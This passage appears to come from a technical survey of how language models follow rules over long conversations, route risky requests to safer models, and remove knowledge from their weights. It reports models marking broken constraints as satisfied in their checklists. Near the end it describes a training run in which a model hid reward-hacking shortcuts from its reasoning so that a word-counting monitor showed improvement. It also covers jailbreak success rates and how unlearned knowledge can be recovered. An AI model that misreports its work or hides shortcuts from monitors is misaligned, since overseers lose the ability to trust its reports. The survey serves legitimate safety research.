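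A preregistered replication with DeepSeek V4 Pro did not reproduce the asymmetry. At a depth of ten turns, the model obeyed prohibitions in 39% of cases and requirements in none. In Gamage's figures for Mistral at turn 16, the gap was 67 points in the other direction. The reversal is strong evidence against a general law that requirements outlast prohibitions. It is weaker evidence about how compliance changes over time, because a rate of zero may mean that the model never adopted the requirement.

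In the same project, the filler text used to lengthen conversations happened to repeat some of the rules' wording. Longer conversations therefore contained more accidental reminders, which could make a rule seem more durable than it is. Other experiments of this kind could have the same problem.

### Restating a rule while breaking it

If a model breaks a rule because it no longer has access to it, it should also be unable to repeat the rule. *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) tested this with a benchmark called DriftBench. Seven models developed research proposals from 38 briefs, each with five to eight firm constraints and several banned moves. Over six turns, the user asked for changes such as making the proposal more novel or adding another component. After each of the first five turns, the model was asked in a separate request to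 restate the brief.

The models restated the constraints almost perfectly, but how often their final proposals broke one depended on the model and the judge. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, the share of conversations in which a model restated the constraints correctly but still broke one ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama-3.3-70B. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the range was 42.1% to 98.7%.

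These rates count constraints that a proposal stretched as well as ones it clearly broke, so the highest rates exaggerate the severity of the problem. Under the Opus judge, about nine in ten failures were stretches. Human raters still found a clear violation in 7.7% of proposals written in a single turn and 36.6% of those written under pressure.

Distance from the rule can't explain much of this. The longest conversation filled only 6.3% of the model's context window, and adherence fell early. Gemini Flash-Lite's failure rate was 42% after the first turn, 79% after the second and 87% after the fifth. Adherence fell less when the user wrote only "Continue" than it did under pressure. A request for one more component can conflict directly with a limit on budget or staff, so the newer instruction may have outweighed the older one.

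Prohibitions were again the rules that models broke least often. They failed in 2.5% of checks, compared with 19.8% for limits on resources.

Asking the models to restate the brief after turns 2 and 4 helped some of them. The failure rate fell from 55% to 36% in Qwen3-235B but only from 93.4% to 92.1% in Llama. In the 229 cases where a model's final checklist included a constraint that its proposal had stretched or broken, the model marked the constraint as satisfied 223 times and never flagged a failure.

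A similar gap between stated and applied rules appears in logic problems. Kawada (2026), in *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning*, used a solver to find contradictions among the commitments a model had made over several turns, then returned them to the model for repair. This almost eliminated contradictions, but 98% to 100% of the remaining errors were answers that ignored an earlier commitment, even though the recorded commitments were consistent. A system that keeps an accurate list of rules therefore still has to check each answer against it.

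### A strong prior or a weaker rule

A prohibition can fail because the model's learned prior strongly favors the prohibited text or because the rule has lost influence, and the two effects combine. Suppose that without a ban, a model would use bullet points in 90% of reports and the word "however" in 10%. A ban lowers the log-odds of each by 4 early in a conversation, but by only 2 later.

| | No ban | Early in the conversation | Later |
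|---|---|---|---|
| Bullet points | 90% | 14% | 55% |
| "However" | 10% | 0.2% | 1.5% |

Both bans have weakened by the same amount, but only the ban on bullet points has visibly failed. Mistral's results look similar. The two bans that weakened most were those on bullet points and code blocks, which are both natural to use in a technical report.

These results can't show whether the rule lost influence or the model's tendency to use bullet points grew stronger, since each reply with bullet points gives the model an example to copy in the next. Running the same conversations without the ban would show how much that tendency grows by itself. Replacing the model's earlier replies with ones that obey the rules would show how much of the decline in compliance comes from copying.

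Vasileva's ban on a letter is clearer evidence that the prior causes violations. The ban failed about half the time even when it was the only rule, and 71% of the violations came in the first fifth of the answer, so neither competing rules nor a long text can be the main cause. The banned letters were fairly common, so leaving one out means avoiding many ordinary words.

DriftBench provides the best evidence that rules can lose influence, because the models could still state the rules and failures increased when the user's requests conflicted with them. The competing requests reduced the rules' influence, and the rules' age probably mattered little. In such cases, repeating a rule may help less than telling the model which instruction takes priority.

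Mittal's experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations, because in many failures the model may have interpreted the rule as not covering the added task. The DeepSeek V4 Pro replication can't either without a baseline for the model's behavior without the rules. Neither explanation fits the missing tool calls, because the mask would have blocked them regardless of the probability the model assigned to them.

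## Routing risky requests to another model or prompt

A model follows each rule in its prompt less often as more rules are added. An operator can avoid some of this decline by applying each rule only to the requests it concerns. A router sends only the risky requests to another model, another prompt or a rewriting step, so the other requests don't carry the extra rules.

### How a router works

Routing takes three steps:

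1. A check estimates whether a request, or a draft answer, falls under a prohibition. The check can be a keyword search, a small trained classifier or the model itself with a special prompt.
2. A rule turns the result into a choice of path.
3. The chosen path writes the answer or rewrites the draft.

*vLLM Semantic Router* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a general-purpose router of this kind. A hospital, for example, could use it to send sensitive questions only to models that run on its own computers. Its keyword searches take less than a millisecond, and its neural classifiers take 10 to 120 milliseconds. These checks run in parallel, so adding more need not add much delay.

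Routing doesn't change the first model's learned prior. If a forbidden word has a 97% chance of coming next on the usual path, it still has that chance whenever the router misses a request. Switching to another prompt for the same model changes only how strongly the instruction counteracts the prior, while switching to another model brings in a different prior, which may make the word more or less likely.

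### Misses and false alarms

If the check catches a share c of risky requests, the violation rate that remains on those requests is

c × (rate on the alternative path) + (1 − c) × (rate on the usual path)

Suppose the usual path violates the rule on 40% of risky requests, the alternative on 2%, and the check catches 90% of risky requests. The overall violation rate on risky requests is then 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 40% = 5.8%. Missed requests account for 4 of those 5.8 points, so even a perfect alternative would only reduce the rate to 4%. If the check instead caught 99% of risky requests, the rate would fall to 2.4%.

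This assumes that the usual model breaks the rule as often on missed requests as on the others. But the missed requests may be unusual, and if the model breaks the rule on 60% of them, the total is 7.8%.

The check also flags harmless requests. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are risky, and the check flags 90 of them along with 5% of the harmless ones. It then flags 495 harmless requests, which make up 85% of everything it flags. If the usual model answers 90% of harmless requests well and the alternative answers 80% well, sending those 495 requests to the alternative loses about 50 good answers. Refusing every flagged request instead loses about 446.

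False alarms also add up across rules. With ten independent checks that each flag 1% of harmless requests, 9.6% of harmless requests would set off at least one.

### PrimeGuard

Manczak, Zemour and colleagues (2024), in *PrimeGuard*, built a router out of a single model with different prompts and no extra training. Their policy had 15 rules, including bans on malware, political campaigning and tailored financial advice. One copy of the model, the guard, reads the policy and some worked examples. It puts each request into one of three categories and writes a short tip on how to answer:

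- **No violation:** a second copy, whose prompt only asks it to be helpful, answers with the help of the tip.
- **Direct violation:** the second copy receives a tip to refuse politely.
- **Potential violation:** the guard reconsiders the request and its own assessment, then writes the answer itself.

The researchers compared this with the model's existing training alone, with the policy placed in the system prompt, and with a safety reminder added to each request. They also tested intention analysis, in which the model describes the purpose of a request before answering it.

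Language models scored safety on about 1,740 prompts that invited violations and rated helpfulness from 1 to 5 on 200 ordinary requests. Their safety and refusal judgements agreed well with people's. A refusal counted as false if the prompt was harmless but resembled a risky one.

| Method | Mistral-7B: safe answers | Helpfulness | False refusals | Mixtral-8x22B: safe answers | Helpfulness | False refusals |
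|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing training only | 48.9% | 3.99 | 0.0% | 60.8% | 4.17 | 0.8% |
| Policy in the prompt | 75.0% | 3.93 | 7.2% | 77.2% | 4.14 | 0.8% |
| Reminder | 84.4% | 3.82 | 2.4% | 84.7% | 4.09 | 1.6% |
| Intention analysis | 97.8% | 3.57 | 6.4% | 97.1% | 4.05 | 0.0% |
| PrimeGuard | 97.2% | 4.01 | 10.4% | 97.0% | 4.29 | 0.0% |

With only its existing training, Mixtral gave unsafe answers to 39% of the risky prompts, close to the 40% in the example above. The guard reduced this to 3%, so it must have caught at least 92% of the risky prompts, assuming Mixtral gave unsafe answers to the missed prompts at the same 39% rate.

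Intention analysis was as safe as PrimeGuard, so the safety gain doesn't depend on separate routes. The routes mainly preserved helpfulness, whereas intention analysis puts every request, even harmless ones, through the cautious procedure.

A further test on Mistral shows the same trade-off. When Manczak and colleagues sent every request down the "potential violation" route, unsafe answers to risky requests fell from 48 to 32 and false refusals of borderline requests fell from 13 to 5, but helpfulness on ordinary requests dropped from 4.01 to 3.5. A router helps here because it keeps most ordinary requests off that route.

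The paper also claims that PrimeGuard made Mixtral more helpful than it was without the policy. That increase, from 4.17 to 4.29, is small for a test with 200 prompts and no reported margin of error.

PrimeGuard depends on how well the model can act as its own guard. With Phi-3-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, it raised false refusals from 12% to 20% and lowered helpfulness from 3.88 to 3.74. In 1% to 5% of cases, the guard's output wasn't in the format the program needed. Each request also takes at least two runs of the model.

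Tests on a fixed set of prompts also overstate a model's safety against a persistent attacker. An automated attacker that revised its prompts after each failure succeeded on 8% of its goals against the routed Mixtral and 38% against the routed Mistral, compared with 100% against both models without routing.

The paper compares routing with training only indirectly, through Llama-3-8B, a similar-sized model that was trained more strictly than Mistral-7B. Llama gave safe answers to 97.6% of the risky prompts, scored 3.99 for helpfulness, and had a false refusal rate of 8.0%. Routing therefore brought Mistral to about Llama's level. But the two models differ in many other ways, and Meta did not train Llama on these 15 rules. A direct test would fine-tune Mistral on the policy and compare it with the routed version.

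### Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic used routing to offer the public a class of model that it had previously limited to selected organizations. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) announced two versions with the same weights. Vetted partners received Mythos 5, which had some safeguards lifted, while the public received Fable 5, which had classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (extracting a model's abilities to train a competing one). When a classifier flagged a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user received a notice.

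PrimeGuard's alternative routes produce more cautious answers, whereas Anthropic's fallback reduces risk by sending flagged requests from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, which can do less harm. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards, but even when it helps with a flagged request, it lacks the abilities that made Fable 5 risky.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, explains how the cybersecurity check works. A probe monitors the model's internal activations on all traffic and flags whatever looks related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines the flagged conversations, and the system combines the two results. This avoids running the slower check on all traffic, but that check can't catch anything the probe misses.

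In Anthropic's tests of cybersecurity skills, the classifiers fired so consistently that Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8. The ability was still in the weights, though. With the safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 turned known Firefox crashes into working exploits in 245 of 250 trials. Anthropic can serve vetted defenders and the public with one model only because it did not remove the knowledge from the weights.

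Fable 5 launched with another safeguard, which users could not see, against requests to help develop frontier language models. According to the original description, which the software developer Willison (2026) quoted on his blog, the system would keep using Fable 5 but make it less effective by modifying the prompt, steering its activations or applying a light form of fine-tuning. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

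According to Fortune (2026), researchers and developers began criticizing the policy within hours, and Anthropic reversed it. The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 lists the replacement, a fallback to an Opus model, under June 11.

Hidden routing makes false alarms harder to correct. A user who triggers one gets a worse answer without knowing why, so they have no reason to rephrase the request or report the error.

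### The cost of a wide margin

Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to flag some requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin" and explains that a wider margin blocks more harmless requests but misses fewer harmful ones. At launch, the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, but nearly all of those sessions could have been harmless. If one session in 10,000 were malicious and the classifiers flagged 5% of sessions, at least 499 of every 500 flagged sessions would be harmless.

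False-positive rates also differed widely from the average in some subjects. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small unsigned test, put 120 harmless exam questions to the model. The classifiers blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes, but only 11 of 15 on virology. They blocked none of the 45 on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions.

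Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company chose to launch the model with almost all biology queries blocked, because improving the classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

With the fallback, these blocks reduced accuracy much less than refusals would have. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports results from Vals AI, a company that tests models, on a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.2% when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions and 55.6% when each block counted as a failure. Opus 4.8 must therefore have correctly answered about 38% of all the questions.

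The loss may be larger on long tasks, where the two models differ more. On Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards switched to Opus 4.8. The two groups contained different tasks, so the switch may not explain the whole gap.

Anthropic has since changed its classifiers several times. In late June, it added one that blocked a reported bypass of the cybersecurity safeguards in over 99% of cases but also flagged more routine coding. In August, it rewrote the biology classifier's rules to describe in detail which harmless uses were exempt, then retrained the classifier on new examples. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Anthropic checked that the new version still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests, but it didn't publish a miss rate, so outsiders can't tell how much the change reduced protection.

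In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reported about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in the company's coding tool. Part of that drop occurred because the company began allowing the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Fewer interventions therefore do not always mean that the classifier has become more accurate.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes the current rules, which also cover Fable 5.2. Flagged requests about biology or frontier model development go to Opus 5, and those about offensive cybersecurity go to Opus 4.8. Attempts to extract the model's reasoning have no fallback model. The checks cover files and search results as well as the user's own words, so a document can trigger a switch. In Anthropic's apps, the conversation then stays on the Opus model until the user changes it back, so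 one false alarm can affect many later answers.

### Subjects and habits

Routing makes the most sense when the safer model or prompt has drawbacks that rule out using it for everyone. When Anthropic also tested Fable 5.1 without its classifiers, adding the system prompt from the company's chat app raised the share of harmful requests that got a harmless response from 94.7% to 99.5%. Refusals of harmless requests rose from zero to only 0.34%. A prompt that adds so few refusals can go into every conversation, whereas sending every conversation to Opus would defeat the purpose of offering Fable.

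Routing also requires a feature of the request that the check can recognize. A check can usually detect that a question is about viruses before the model answers, but the user's purpose is much harder to detect. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A classifier that can't distinguish such work from an attempt to make a poison has to block both or allow both.

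Some violations can't be predicted from the request. If a customer asks Nike's chatbot which running shoes are best for wide feet, the answer might mention a competitor even though the question doesn't. A router that checks the draft answer could catch this and send the draft to be rewritten. However, the system would then have to finish and check each draft before showing it, which delays every answer, even those that need no change.

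Routing works less well for verbal habits, because a habit such as using em dashes can appear in an answer to any request. A dash is easy to detect in a draft, but if nearly every draft contains one, the router sends nearly every request to the second model or prompt. The operator might as well use that model or prompt from the start, provided it doesn't produce the same habit.

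## Removing content from the weights

Routing keeps forbidden abilities away from most users, but it leaves those abilities in the weights. A developer who publishes a model's weights can't rely on a router, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without one. The remaining option is to build a model without the prohibited content in its weights.

### Silence and ignorance

A model that never writes about a subject may have no information about it in its weights, or it may have learned not to mention it. Its violation rate is zero in either case, but further training on unrelated text can reveal the difference. Suppose a model can't answer questions about virology until someone trains it on articles about sport and geography. The articles didn't contain the answers, so the weights must already have contained them.

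If the further training does cover virology, a model that relearns the subject much faster than one that was never trained on it has probably kept most of its original knowledge.

Ordinary fine-tuning tends to suppress content in a model's output without removing it from the weights. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier study by Jain and colleagues, which found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities and leaves them intact.

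### Unlearning after training

Unlearning starts with a finished model and a forget set, the text that the model should lose. Most methods minimize a sum of two terms:

L(θ) = L_forget(θ) + λ L_retain(θ)

The second term keeps the model's behaviour on other text close to what it was, and λ sets its weight. The methods differ mainly in the first term. Gradient ascent uses the log-probability of the forget set, so training makes that text less likely. A log-probability has no lower limit, so training can keep lowering it to the point of damaging the rest of the model. Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats the forget set as rejected responses in DPO, with no chosen ones, and its updates shrink once the text has become unlikely. Some developers instead train the model to answer "I don't know".

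Circuit breaking changes the model's internal states instead. Let h be the original model's state on some text and h_θ the state of the model in training. On the forget set, the method minimizes

max(0, cos(h_θ, h))

The cosine is 1 when the two states point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Training therefore scrambles the states that forbidden text produces, while a second term keeps the states for other text unchanged.

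Researchers compare such methods on standard benchmarks. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes four of them:

| Benchmark | What the model should forget |
|---|---|
| TOFU | Facts about invented authors, which the model first memorizes |
| MUSE | Harry Potter books and news articles |
| WMDP | Hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity |
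| RWKU | Facts about 200 famous people |

The TOFU benchmark uses fictional authors so that researchers can train a second model that has certainly never seen data about them. This second model is the standard for successful forgetting. But *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) points out that TOFU, MUSE and RWKU evaluate forgetting by the model's output, so a model can pass by withholding content that is still in its weights.

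A little further training can often restore unlearned content. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that models unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO or "I don't know" training quickly regained facts about the fictitious writers in the TOFU benchmark. The paper's own method held up better, though not as well as retraining without those facts. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) suggests that this happens because existing methods mostly change the strongest components of the model's internal states, and further training easily reverses those changes. Changes to weaker components lasted longer.

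Newer evaluations therefore also examine the model's internals. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) compares changes in three kinds of content: what the model should forget, closely related material it should keep, and general material. If the related material changes as much as the target, the method has damaged the model's knowledge of a whole field instead of removing one subject. The paper also distinguishes removing a concept from undoing the effect of particular documents, since a model could lose every trace of one article about a virus and still retain information about the virus from other sources.

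Hidden-state probes can detect leftover knowledge, but developers may be tempted to train the model against them. *Measure, Don't Optimize* treats as an open question whether such measures stay reliable when training targets them directly.

### Filtering the data first

Filtering avoids these problems by keeping the model from learning the content at all. Developers minimize the ordinary training loss on the documents that pass the filter. But they have to choose the forbidden subject before training, and retrain the model from scratch if they change their minds.

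O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering on biology that could help someone make a weapon. They used a relatively harmless stand-in, the kind of specialist knowledge that the WMDP benchmark covers. Their filter has two stages:

1. A program searches each document for terms from a blocklist, which a language model compiled from 24,453 specialist papers. It keeps any document with fewer than two of these terms.
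2. A small classifier reads the other documents and removes those it judges to be about the forbidden subject.

The word search takes little compute and clears more than 90% of documents, so few documents reach the classifier. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used to train the model.

The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens of general text and then 50 billion tokens of a mix richer in instructions and specialist material. They filtered the general text with the word search alone, removing every document it caught, or 8.42% of the total. For the mix, a strong filter used only the word search and removed 9.36%, while a weak filter used both the word search and the classifier and removed 4.96%. The researchers repeated a few documents in the filtered data so that all models trained on the same number of tokens.

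Such filters discard a lot of harmless text. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, cite a precision of 44% and a recall of 98% for the classifier from *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien and colleagues. At those rates, for every 1,000 documents the filter removes, about 560 are harmless, and it misses about nine that it should have removed. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately chose to remove too much rather than too little.

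### What the filtered models knew

Measuring a model's ignorance was harder than expected because the model can guess. In the original WMDP biology test, always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer without seeing the question, which left 868. They also ran a 1,076-question version that never shows the model the options together and instead compares the probability the model assigns to each answer.

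On this version, the filtered models scored no better than chance. They did worse than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice questions, as intended, but circuit breaking lowered scores further. The filtered models showed no loss in unrelated abilities on tests of common sense, reading and 53 academic subjects outside biology.

The advantage of filtering appeared when the researchers trained the models further on ordinary Wikipedia text. The models with circuit breaking quickly regained their biology knowledge, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. That text was not about the forbidden subject, so circuit breaking must have hidden knowledge that was still in the weights.

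The filtered models also resisted training on the forbidden subject itself, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Methods applied after training typically fail within a few hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens isn't much in absolute terms, and it is about 0.05% of what the models had already been trained on. They expect good training text to be the bottleneck, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

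These results come from models that had no instruction training and were much weaker than current commercial ones. The researchers stopped once the unfiltered model scored 50% on the original WMDP test, so the filter had only a moderate amount of learning to prevent. A larger model might learn more from the relevant documents that a filter misses.

### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

A model can use a fact that it never learned if the fact is in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract. With the abstract, the filtered models answered well, so they could still understand text about the facts that filtering had removed.

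Circuit breaking did better here because it disrupts the model's internal states whenever the subject comes up, whatever the source. The two methods therefore complement each other, but no combination of them withstood both further training and an abstract in the prompt.

A company that runs its own model could make use of this limit by filtering the training data and putting the sensitive material in a database that only trusted users can access. If a published model has a search tool, the harm may be small, because a person who can find the material with the tool could probably find it without the model.

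The researchers also tried replacing knowledge with falsehoods by having Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the specialist papers with errors, some subtle and some absurd, and mixing the results into the training text. This did not improve on filtering, and further training on the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that even wrong text about biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better. Replacing a forbidden text with a distorted version may leave more knowledge of the subject in the model than deleting it would.

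### Learning in weights that can be deleted

Filtering depends on labels, so a biology filter will miss a document labelled "history" that explains how a disease spreads. Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, controls which weights each training example can change. Developers use it to try to confine the forbidden subject to a chosen part of the network, which they then delete. Despite its name, the method doesn't choose a path through the network at run time.

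Shilov and colleagues, several of them at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, developed a version called selective gradient masking. They divide the weights into a small set θ_forget, for the subject to be removed, and the rest, θ_retain. A training step on labelled text about that subject is

θ_forget ← θ_forget − η ∇L, with θ_retain unchanged

where L is the ordinary loss and η the step size. Other text follows different rules:

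| Training text | θ_forget | θ_retain |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the forbidden subject | Updated | Frozen |
| Labelled as something else | Switched off | Updated |
| Unlabelled | Updated | Updated |

During training, the developers switch off θ_forget for some of the text so that the rest of the network learns to work without these parameters. After training, they set θ_forget to zero.

The main test is the unlabelled text, because forbidden material in it can change any weight. In a small experiment, researchers trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, then removed the Spanish from its weights. When they left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, the remaining network learned as much from those 144 million tokens as an ordinary model would from 965,000, which is a leak of less than 1%. Across models of 8 to 64 million parameters, the larger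 ones leaked less.

The researchers' explanation is that the confinement reinforces itself. Once labelled examples have taught the dedicated weights Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text mainly changes those weights too. Their measurements partly support this. Spanish text produced much larger relative updates to the dedicated weights than English text did, but the difference was slight for the other weights.

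The main test removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters, trained on English Wikipedia. In each layer, one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward units were set aside for biology. For comparison, a weak filter removed only the biology articles, while a strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. At any level of general ability, masking left the model worse at biology than either filter did. Masking required the equivalent of about 5% more compute.

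Shilov and colleagues then measured how much biology text it took to restore each model to the level of one that had never had its biology knowledge removed. They included RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts a trained model's internal states.

| Method | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

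The unlearned model needed about a seventh as much text as the filtered models, so it had probably kept much of its knowledge of biology. Masking worked as well as leaving the articles out of training, but part of that result may be because the masked model was slightly weaker overall. In the later stages, it learned at a similar rate to a weakly filtered model of equal general ability.

These models are very small by current standards, and the researchers measured how well the models predicted biology text, not whether they could help with a dangerous task. The researchers also expect a masked model to use facts in the prompt, as the filtered models did.

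One training run can produce two models, one with the dedicated weights and one without. Anthropic uses classifiers to separate Fable from Mythos. With gradient masking, a company could instead give the public a model without the knowledge and keep the full model for vetted users. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes keeping the dedicated part in a single model and checking a user's credentials whenever that part activates. Nobody has tested this in a large language model.

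### Learning from punished examples

Training a model against a text can store that text in its weights. A model can lower the probability of a particular password only if it stores something about that password. Roger (2023), in *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, tested whether a model could output this stored information.

He used Pythia-160M and random passwords of 16 tokens drawn from a set of 26. The training had three phases:

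1. The model learned to write random passwords after the word "regular".
2. DPO punished 2,560 particular passwords after "regular", with random passwords as the chosen responses. The model saw each punished password 60 times.
3. Roger trained the model to write 95% of the punished passwords after the word "reverse", while continuing to punish all of them after "regular".

The remaining 5% of the passwords appeared only as punished examples. At the best point in the third phase, the model gave their tokens an average probability 13% higher than chance after "reverse", and this held over eight runs. If the model had stored these passwords only to avoid them, "reverse" should not have made it more likely to write them.

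The effect is small. It raises the chance of guessing one token from 3.8% to about 4.3%. For a whole password, that makes a correct guess about seven times as likely, but the chance is still less than one in a billion trillion. To get this result, Roger had to freeze half of the network in the second phase and use the two prefixes, and the effect disappeared in some models.

Still, the model in this experiment could learn the passwords only from the punishment, whereas an ordinary jailbreak gets a model to write something it could already write before its safety training. A commenter on Roger's forum post, *LLMs Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, suggests that the model learns a list of things to avoid, which can make the whole list easier to single out. Someone who can read the logits may be able to identify a password without the model writing it, since unusually low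 values can reveal what training punished.

Including prohibited text in rejected examples hardly matters for the phrases that FTPO penalizes, because the model can already produce "Elara". But if a leaked reply contains a real customer's password, developers should replace the password with an invented one before using the reply as a rejected example.

### Training that hides shortcuts

Training on a model's written reasoning can also hide a behaviour without removing it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small run, not part of any production model, in which training put direct pressure on the reasoning. Google tracked how often the model took shortcuts, meaning that it earned the reward without doing the task properly, for example by exploiting a flaw in the grader.

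During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its answers became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A monitor that counted suspicious words would therefore have recorded a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, in line with the 26% rise, the number it didn't mention would have grown from 11 to 46, and the number it did mention would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The number of suspicious words fell much more steeply, perhaps because the model still mentioned most shortcuts but wrote less about them.

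Google also examined a comparable run in which the training process no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the model's silence about them. That pressure doesn't explain why shortcuts became more common, since a model can discover more of them during training with or without it. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes similar incidents at Anthropic.

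### Why common words and punctuation stay

Biology knowledge can be removed from a model's weights because the details appear in a small share of documents and the model can do most other things without them. Commas, em dashes and the word "however" are harder to remove because they appear in a large share of documents and the model needs them for many other tasks.

In the human essays that Freeburg counted, em dashes appeared 3.23 times per 1,000 words. If they were distributed at random, 96% of 1,000-word documents would contain at least one, and a filter that removed those documents would leave almost nothing to train on. Developers could instead replace every dash with a comma, but the model would learn to write commas where dashes had been, and it couldn't quote a sentence correctly if the original had a dash. Masking the dash at inference time has much the same effect without any training,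 and an operator can remove the mask.

Gradient routing fails for a similar reason. Nearly every training example contains commas, so labelling those examples as forbidden would send almost everything the model learns into the weights that developers plan to delete.

Unlearning can be applied to a finished model, but it tends to suppress neighbouring words too. *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation* (2019) penalized hostile replies such as "i shall take my revenge". This made almost every word in those replies less likely, although only "take my revenge" expresses the threat in this example. FTPO limits this damage by penalizing a single token in a particular context, but the model can still use that token elsewhere.

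Habits may also be hard to filter out because they don't depend on precise facts. O'Brien and colleagues cite other studies in which filtering toxic text out of the training data sometimes made models easier to provoke with hostile prompts. They hypothesize that filtering works for knowledge that comes from a few documents, but not for habits such as rudeness, which a model can pick up from many sources or piece together by itself.

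A pretraining filter also can't reach a habit that begins after pretraining, as the goblins in OpenAI's models did.
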